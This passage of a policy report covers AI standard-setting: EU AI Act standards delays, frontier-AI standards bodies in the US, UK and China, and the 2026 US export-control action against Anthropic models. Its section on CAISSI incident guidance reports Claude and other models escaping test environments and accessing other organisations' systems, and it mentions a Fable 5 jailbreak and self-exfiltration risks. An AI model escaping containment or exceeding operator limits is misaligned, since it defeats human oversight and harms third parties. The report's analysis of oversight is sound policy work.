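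Civil society groups had a broader complaint, which began before October. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission had said in response to an earlier request that it held no documents showing who the experts worked for. According to the Ombudsman, it had also said that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes widely.

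The affiliations matter more once a small group takes over the drafting, because a company's employee has fewer people to persuade in a group of ten than in a group of a hundred. Outsiders need to know who the members are before they can judge whether the text favours anyone. The boards could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the members' names and employers with each draft.

The Ombudsman's inquiry lasted more than a year. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thanked the Commission for a detailed response but told its president that important issues remained. On 27 November she asked for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards, as her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By then the committee had finished its first standard and written most of the text of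 several others.

### The first standard fails its enquiry

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the furthest along. It sets out how providers should organise their compliance with the Act, from design to reporting serious incidents. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | CEN and CENELEC approve the project |
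| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens |
| 22 January 2026 | Enquiry closes, and the draft fails |
| 2 to 6 March 2026 | Experts meet in London to settle disputed comments |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes, and the standard passes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

The draft missed both thresholds at the enquiry. Too few national members voted in favour, and their votes also fell short when weighted by population. The draft drew 1,288 comments. The new voting incentive may have contributed to the result, but a draft with that many comments might have failed under the old rules too.

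Because the enquiry had failed, CEN and CENELEC could not use the October package's shortcut of skipping the formal vote. The committee revised the text, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote closed on 11 June, 20 weeks after the enquiry closed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the standard passed that month, making it the first to finish.

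Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation to 14 October. The Commission therefore took three more months to give the standard legal effect.

### The other standards in late 2026

The remaining standards are well behind the timetable that JTC 21 presented in November 2025. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed all of them as under development in July 2026.

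| Subject | Plan at the end of 2025 | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finished draft by mid-December | Enquiry began in May; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Revised draft before Christmas | Enquiry began on 7 May |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry from 23 January | Enquiry began on 28 May |
| Transparency, human oversight (prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3) | Enquiry from 23 January, in one document with logging | Separate drafts in July |
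| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February | Draft due to go to the Commission in February |
| Bias, datasets (prEN 18283 and 18284) | Working drafts by early 2026 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June; still drafts in July |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enquiry by February | Still a draft in July |

The May dates come from the CEN drafts: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The logging draft reached its enquiry four months late and with a narrower scope than planned.

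National consultations on the same draft can also end months apart. SIS (2026), the Swedish standards body, took comments on the risk management draft until 1 July. The German consultation ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), perhaps because DIN published the draft in German as well as English. An emergency procedure covering several countries would need a rule on whether a translation must be ready before the comment period starts.

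Some of the delay comes from the Commission, which now assesses each requested standard before the public enquiry as well as at the end. In late 2025 it found that the cybersecurity draft would not qualify for citation, and the drafting team had to rewrite much of it. The early check is sensible, because a standard that passes every vote and then fails the legal review wastes far more time. But it added weeks at the beginning of the process while the boards were trying to save time at the end.

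It is hard to tell how much the October package helped. The drafting group may have finished some texts sooner than the working groups would have, but the vote-skipping measure had produced no published standard by July 2026. With the main drafts entering their enquiries only in May or later, the committee had little chance of delivering the whole set by the end of the year.

### Common specifications

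Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not fit the request or give too little protection to fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time.

Representatives of the member states vote on the text of common specifications. Companies that follow the specifications get the same presumption of compliance as with a harmonised standard, while those that don't must justify their own solution as at least equivalent. Common specifications therefore put more pressure on companies than a standard does. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same subject.

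The missed deadline of April 2025 gave the Commission an argument for using this power. But CEN and CENELEC kept forecasting delivery within about a year, which could count as a reasonable time. The Commission might also have struggled to write the rules. In February 2025 it assembled about a dozen officials to review all the drafts. A group that size could find problems but probably couldn't write replacements for a whole set of standards. The Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would issue common specifications if the standards were deficient. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties instead.

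Article 41 is awkward as an emergency tool because the Commission must request a standard and see the request fail before it can adopt its own text. In an emergency, it could set a deadline of a few weeks and have its text ready in case the standards bodies refused the request or missed the deadline. The power also extends to the duties of general-purpose AI providers, so such a text could in principle cover frontier models.

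### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The harmonised standards cover high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act, and for these the EU used a code of practice. Independent experts wrote it with comments from AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. They started in September 2024 and published the code in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline but just before the duties began to apply.

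A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show another way that it meets the Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

The experts finished in under a year partly because much of the code consists of process rules. One commitment, for example, requires a company to decide who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

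The difficulty came later, when companies had to work out what the rule meant. More than a year after the rule was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of this one commitment and a detailed checklist for dividing up the four tasks. Process rules written quickly often need this kind of follow-up, and a body that issues them in an emergency should publish a worked example with them.

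The code is a more useful precedent than JTC 21's work for addressing a danger in a frontier model, because it already covers the companies that develop these models. But nine months is a long time if a model is causing harm, and a company can decline to sign a new commitment it dislikes.

### Postponing the duties

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a latest possible start date. The European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted an amendment on 8 July 2026 that set fixed dates. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would originally have applied.

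According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they moved to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the need to allow time for the standards as a reason for the delay.

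Fixed start dates were the better choice. Companies that will have to comply also have employees on JTC 21, so if the law had applied only once the committee finished, those companies would have had an incentive to delay the standards. A fixed date removes that incentive and lets everyone plan, but the duties could again begin before the standards are ready.

Supporters of the postponement could reasonably say that companies should not have to guess what a new law requires. But the delay does not make high-risk systems safer, and people affected by them will have less protection than the original Act promised, such as a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027.

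The same amendment banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament added the ban to the Commission's proposal during negotiations, and it applied from 2 December 2026, about a year after the proposal. Lawmakers could act without waiting for a technical standard because they were prohibiting a use. The ban also covers systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" against such images, which leaves open the technical question of which measures are reasonable.

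Revising Regulation 1025/2012, the general law on European standardisation, would be a slower remedy. It could create an emergency procedure with a test of urgency and an expiry date, so that technical boards would not have to improvise. Any such change would face the demands JTC 21's critics have made. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups, calls for stronger participation by small firms and unions, and for easier public access to standards.

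### Whether the EU's 2024 emergency rules reach AI

The EU already has emergency rules for some product standards. After shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic, it passed the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act in 2024, together with two laws that amended older product legislation. Once the member states have declared an emergency, the Commission can designate goods essential for responding to it. National authorities may then allow these goods onto the market before they have completed the usual checks, and the Commission can adopt common specifications for them.

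These rules cover machinery, radio equipment, lifts and protective equipment, among other products. They do not amend the AI Act, so the Commission cannot use them to write urgent requirements for high-risk systems or frontier models. They might apply to AI indirectly when it is part of a covered product. Machinery is the most likely case, because the 2026 amendment took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules and left it mainly to machinery law.

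Even there, the rules would be a poor fit for a dangerous AI system. Their purpose is to get scarce goods to people faster, as with masks in 2020. Article 46 of the AI Act similarly lets a national authority temporarily authorise a high-risk system that has not finished its assessment, for reasons such as public security or protecting life. A newly discovered danger in an AI system would usually call for a stricter requirement or a halt instead.

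### A legal deadline, not a new danger

The October package was an expedited route. The boards acted because the law had a start date and the standards were late. They did not identify a new hazard or claim that anyone would be hurt while the committee finished its work. "Exceptional and temporary" described the shortened procedure, but the standards it produced would stay in place until someone revised them.

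The case is still a good argument for keeping at least a short round of outside comment in an emergency, particularly when the drafters have worked together for a long time. A working group of specialists agreed unanimously on the quality management draft, but the national bodies then rejected it. If CEN and CENELEC had treated the experts' agreement as sufficient, they would have published a text that lacked the support of the countries expected to use it.

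Skipping the formal vote also could not shorten the longest part of the process. The first citation came 41 months after the first request, and 29 of those months had passed before the enquiry opened. The drafting group addressed this earlier delay, but the boards did not create the group until two and a half years after the request.

The timing of the change probably made the opposition worse. People who had spent years on the drafts learned near the end that a smaller group would finish them. If there had already been rules for when a drafting group could take over and how its members would be chosen, critics could still have disliked the decision, but they would have had more difficulty calling it a departure from the agreed process.

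Europe responded to the late standards mainly by postponing the legal deadline, which is possible when the deadline is the only source of urgency. If a model already in use were helping people attack hospitals, postponing the rules would prolong the harm. The authorities would need a way to restrict the model while experts wrote the standards.

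## Bodies that could write urgent standards for frontier AI

In 2026 several bodies in the United States and Britain started or planned work on safety standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They include a formal standards committee, two government institutes and a self-regulatory organisation that three AI companies want to set up. China's committee for cybersecurity standards was already publishing quickly produced technical documents on generative AI in 2024. An urgent rule from any of these bodies would help only if the body could approve it in time and companies had a reason to follow it.

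### A formal committee on frontier risk

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) is an accredited American developer, so it works under ANSI's rules on balance, public comment and appeals. In June 2026 it was recruiting participants for a project on the risks specific to frontier AI, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project will produce a framework covering all of risk management, and anyone from industry, government, universities or civil society may contribute. The announcement set no completion date.

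The Frontier Model Forum, a safety group to which most of the leading AI companies belong, supports the project. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, was due to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's July conference, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Industry support makes companies more likely to use the standard, but it also makes the allocation of votes important. Under ANSI's usual limit for safety standards, developers of frontier models could hold at most a third of the seats. A consultant paid by a developer, or a software firm that depends on one developer's model, might still be counted in another category. INCITS could reduce this problem by asking members who funds their work and classifying them accordingly.

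INCITS may already have an emergency route, because it can use ANSI's three-week procedure for provisional standards unless its own rules provide an alternative. Having a committee in place would also avoid a delay like the 12 weeks that passed before ASHRAE's infection committee first met.

The committee would still need a draft, and NIST has a programme that could provide one. In its "zero drafts" initiative, NIST collects views from interested parties and writes a preliminary text, which a standards body can put through its own procedure. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, describes the aims as wider participation and faster development. The initiative could shorten the drafting, which takes much of the time needed to develop a standard. To prepare for emergencies, NIST could keep partly finished drafts on foreseeable dangers, such as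 a model copying itself out of its developer's systems. However, a zero draft has no authority of its own, and the committee that receives it may rewrite it.

### The case for leaving the frontier to others

Roberts and Ziosi doubt that formal standards bodies should do this kind of work. They conclude that bodies such as ISO and IEC should standardise settled, "trailing-edge" practice and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to faster institutions. Their study took fairness in large language models as its case and drew on interviews with 50 experts who write standards, use them, or work for competing institutions.

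One reason they give is that even ISO's fast-track procedures are slow compared with AI development. Fast tracks also involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get the text it wants. The technical problem is harder than it used to be. An older hiring program sorts applicants into groups, so an auditor can count how many women it accepts. But a chatbot produces text for many purposes, and experts have not agreed on how to measure whether all of it is fair. This disagreement makes it difficult for a committee that works by consensus to standardise a test.

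Participation is another problem. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, and some interviewees said that multinational companies place their people on several national committees to influence several votes. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Efforts to include more people slowed the work, because latecomers reopened questions the others had nearly settled.

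Some of the companies that know most about frontier models stayed away. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. An AI company can sell a chatbot without any safety standard, whereas internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together. Interviewees also reported that few organisations had adopted international AI standards, partly because so many institutions publish overlapping guidance.

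Fairness also depends on values that technical committees have little practice debating. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which hiring may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of that of the group with the highest rate. One participant said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to apply in Britain.

Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work between institutions. For example, a formal standard would require a company to evaluate its model, and a more detailed specification from another institution would explain how. They mention MLCommons, a consortium that has written safety benchmarks, and the government AI institutes.

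The best answer to Roberts and Ziosi's argument is that an emergency may leave no time to develop a good test. A committee with ISO's full 36 months can wait for experts to settle on one, but when a model is already causing harm, the choice may be between a rough common rule and none. A rough rule is acceptable in a provisional text that expires within two years. Fairness may also be harder to assess than some safety problems. Investigators can usually establish whether an AI agent broke into another company's computers, but people may never agree on whether the agent's writing treats every group fairly. Roberts and Ziosi say that their case study does not represent all of AI.

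This answer works for only some dangers. How much help a model should be allowed to give someone working with a dangerous virus is partly a social judgement, like the level of infection risk that ASHRAE's committee had to choose for buildings. A rushed committee could easily decide it badly.

The study's remedy has a weakness. MLCommons and the government institutes can write quickly because they need fewer people's agreement. If a formal standard only refers to their specifications, the most important details may never face a balanced vote or an appeal. A company that wants to influence the rules will then concentrate on the specification. The study is more convincing about who should write a text than about who should approve it. A formal committee might need years to invent a test for dangerous behaviour, but it could decide within weeks whether to endorse one that an institute had already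 tried.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. On 12 October 2026 it published a plan to work with AI companies and other governments to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. According to the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute said it did not want to impose requirements on developers.

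The UK's AI Security Institute can publish guidance without a ballot, so it hardly needs an emergency route. Its main constraint is access to the models, which companies give it under voluntary agreements. In September the institute published a letter saying that Anthropic had told it that nobody outside the United States had access to a model called Mythos 5.1. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Depending on another government's goodwill for access is a serious weakness in an emergency, because the institute might have to write a rule about a model it has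 never examined.

On 2 December the AI Security Institute published an introduction to monitoring. *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. A standard that required a particular technique could then give false reassurance. An urgent rule on monitoring would be safer if it required developers to show regularly that their method still caught planted examples of bad behaviour.

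Government institutes can be slow, particularly when they work together. An international network that began in 2024 has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The American centre, now called CAISSI

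Britain's main American partner is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026. It was renamed after President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and it remains part of NIST.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's functions, which include writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and evaluating models for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre obtains models through voluntary agreements, and none of its listed functions lets it order a company to submit a model or follow a rule. It also has the job of protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"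 abroad, which may make other governments hesitate to adopt its texts.

CAISI does have practical experience testing AI models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that its staff could see what the models could do. In May it also signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before release.

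CAISSI's guidance on AI incidents is the best example so far of a public body writing a technical text on frontier AI within months. NIST presented the problem in slides dated 14 May (*AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon, 2026). On 16 October, 155 days later, CAISSI published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a task group in NIST's consortium of outside organisations gave feedback.

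The subject was urgent because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes cases where an attacker has tricked the agent with hidden instructions. The definition therefore separates a fault in the agent from an ordinary attack, though the damage may be the same. The guidance also defines a near miss, which lets companies learn from events that did no harm.

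Among other things, the guidance recommends that developers give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use equipment, and have a way to stop them quickly. It tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security "frequently". After an incident, a company should resume work only when its leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment.

Like AAMI's ventilator team, the writers could adapt an existing text, in this case a guide to cybersecurity incidents. They also wrote process rules that set no limit on risk, so a company's leaders decide when it is safe to continue, without needing outside agreement.

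In an emergency, CAISSI could probably extend its incident guidance within weeks. A new limit on "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves what a person can do, would take longer because it would need a test that the centre is still developing. NIST is accepting comments on a draft about evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. The federal government would oversee the new body, and AI companies would provide most of its funding.

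The body would work as follows:

1. It sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that reaches the thresholds is a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer lets others download it.
2. Developers voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests relevant to national security.
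4. Once the tests have proved reliable, the government makes passing them a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

Defining the class by what models can do, rather than by how much computation was used to train them, would cover a smaller model that becomes dangerous. But someone has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and a developer might train a model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, which would make it harder for developers to do that.

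In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said that independent members should form a majority of the proposed watchdog's board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. He hoped that the watchdog would start work before the end of the year.

Two features of the proposal would be useful in an emergency. The body would update its tests often, perhaps quarterly at first, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis did not explain who would decide on a slowdown, what evidence they would need or when it would end. A quarterly update is quick for a standards body, but a model can spread widely in three months, and no later rule can recall every copy of a model released for download.

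Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Hassabis's proposal within a day, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency could compel every company in its field, but Congress would have to create it first, whereas a private body can start with whichever companies agree. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

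### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

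The original plan included government oversight. That part stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House had also told the companies to agree among themselves before it became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

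The Authority would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also work out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. Its planners disagreed about whether it should test models itself. Some wanted it to because they thought the federal centre lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly.

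September reports on the plan described no voting rules, emergency route or enforcement powers. The planners were still considering candidates for chief executive, including Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI.

Without a government supervisor, the Authority would be much less like FINRA than the comparison suggests. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business. An AI company could leave the Authority and keep selling its model. The Authority would also lack an equivalent of the emergency provision in securities law, which relies on the SEC to judge whether an emergency exists. The Authority's founders would have to make that judgment themselves, possibly about a competitor's product.

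Membership may also be incomplete. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). An urgent standard that only three companies followed could still prevent harm from one of their models, but it would do little about a weakness shared across the industry.

### The Joint Commitment

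On 29 September the heads or other senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

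Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

- Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They also make sure that it does not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
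- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This gives Meta a place in some joint work, despite Zuckerberg's view of an industry-wide body. The agreement creates no new legal duty but leaves open putting the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

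In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. For emergencies, the commitment lacks a way to call a meeting at short notice and a rule for adopting a standard when some companies object. If another body issued an urgent standard, the auditors could still check whether each company followed it and report any failure to the board committee. That would work only if the companies had told their auditors beforehand to include such standards in the audit.

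### Industry expertise, money and competition law

There are strong reasons to involve frontier AI companies. Their engineers know how their models work, can run expensive tests and may notice a danger weeks before anyone else. A few companies can also agree on a text much faster than a committee as large as the EU's JTC 21.

But these companies also profit from releasing models early. A safety body that they pay for may hesitate to declare an emergency that would stop a sponsor's product launch. FINRA's money comes from its industry too, so private funding does not rule out independence. Fixed, compulsory fees would be safer than contributions that a company could withdraw after an unwelcome decision. Directors with no recent ties to the companies would also help. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to the Authority, advises the federal testing centre and recently joined the board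 of OpenAI's foundation. Someone with those posts would bring rare expertise, but should not vote on a rule that affects OpenAI.

Self-interest can also lead to rules that are too strict. Large companies can afford tests and audits that might bankrupt a smaller competitor. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups. But established companies would initially help develop the tests that new entrants would have to pass.

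Competition law raises a separate difficulty, because rivals that agree to delay their products may be restricting supply, whatever their reasons. A coordinated slowdown would carry more of this risk than a shared method for reporting incidents. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives American standards bodies some protection. A body that notifies the government generally pays only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of triple, and courts must weigh the benefits of its standard against the harm to competition. The Act protects bodies whose procedures provide openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus, but not the companies that take part.

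As an accredited developer, INCITS is well placed to meet these conditions. A private authority controlled by three competitors would first have to adopt similar procedures, and an emergency route that removed balance or appeals might make the protection uncertain. Congress could solve the problem by giving companies a limited exemption when they follow an emergency standard that a public agency has approved. Antitrust concerns are a good reason to involve the government before an emergency, because companies whose lawyers are unsure may refuse to share information when it would be most useful.

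### China's TC260

China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) can publish technical rules before a national standard is ready by issuing technical documents and practice guides under its own name. These need fewer approvals than national standards do. The committee writes cybersecurity standards under the national standards administration, with close involvement from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

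China's interim rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. In October, TC260 published draft security requirements for these services and gave the public two weeks to comment. It issued the final document on 29 February 2024, less than five months after the draft. A national standard on the same subject followed in April 2025 and took effect that November, so the 2024 document filled a gap of about 20 months.

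The 2024 document includes measurable limits, such as a requirement that a service give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions. Many of the questions concern forbidden content, including political content, so the limits are a poor guide to whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon. But they show that a committee can set numerical limits quickly once the authorities have decided what to prevent.

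The document was formally a technical text, not a law, but companies had good reason to follow it because providers of many public AI services have to register with the regulator, and they used the document for the security assessment required for registration. TC260 could write quickly partly because a government agency was ready to apply the result. This closeness to government also makes it harder for outsiders to challenge a bad requirement.

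In 2025 TC260 also published a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services. Like the American guidance of October 2026, it covers how companies should handle security incidents. It does not set out a procedure for making rules in an emergency. The practice-guide series as a whole is a more useful model for other standards bodies than this guide, because it gives the committee a recognised place to publish an urgent text.

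### Drafting, approval and compliance

| | Who approves a text | Speed | Emergency route | Reason to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS | A committee under ANSI's balance rules | About three weeks for a finished provisional text | ANSI's annex, unless INCITS has its own | A contract, insurer or law that requires it |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | No fixed minimum | Not needed for guidance | Companies' goodwill |
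| CAISSI | The centre and partner agencies | About five months for the incident practices | Not needed for guidance | Companies' goodwill |
| Hassabis's body | Presumably its board, with an independent majority | New tests perhaps every quarter | A coordinated slowdown, without a stated procedure | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US |
| Standards Authority | Not announced | Unknown | None reported | Not announced |
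| Joint Commitment | Not specified | Regular meetings | None | Reputation |
| TC260 | The committee, close to the regulator | Under five months from draft to final text in 2023–2024 | Quick technical documents and practice guides | The regulator's registration process |

In the United States, CAISI and INCITS together look more promising than either alone. CAISI has tested unreleased models and can draft with other agencies, while an INCITS committee could put the text to a balanced vote and set an expiry date. The two would have to agree beforehand on who may ask for an urgent vote and how committee members can see sensitive test results. If a draft describes how a model helped someone attack a computer system, publishing it in full could help others carry out similar attacks.

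This combination would still not make anyone comply. In some industries a large customer can impose a standard on its suppliers, but Roberts and Ziosi point out that this is harder for general-purpose AI because its customers are spread across the whole economy. The federal government might be an exception, since its AI contracts could require suppliers to follow provisional standards on frontier risk from the day a committee approves them. Companies that don't sell to the government, or are willing to lose its contracts, could still ignore the standards.

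## Government orders to suspend or restrict an AI model

Unlike the bodies that write voluntary AI standards, a government can force a company to act, sometimes on the same day. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for all users worldwide. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would subject such orders to a legal test, time limits and court review.

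### The June 2026 action against Mythos and Fable

Anthropic widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, in the second week of June. Few customers could use Mythos 5 because Anthropic feared that it would help with cyberattacks. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes the US government action that followed as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

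| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary government review of frontier models |
| 12 June | Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requires Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model, and Anthropic disables both |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
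| 1 July | Date Anthropic gives for starting to restore access |

The executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company under export law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a legal analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter:

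- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both uses of the law were new, because the department had to treat an AI model as an item it could control and treat access to the model as an export. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so the order cut off American customers too.

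The government did not publish the letter, and accounts of its reasons differ. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

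Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research. Another, single-source report linked the order to fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this concern with the company.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In his final letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. These are promises about conduct, so another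 developer could not use them to work out what tests its own model would have to pass.

### Acting without published criteria

Much of the criticism was about how the government acted. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Reddie described export controls as a "blunt tool" because Congress designed them for goods and information that cross borders. But a frontier model can stay on American computers while people abroad use it over the internet.

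Hoefer worries that a series of individual decisions can start to work like a rule, even though nobody has proposed it or had a chance to comment on it. He accepts that policy on a new technology often starts this way, because events move faster than rulemaking.

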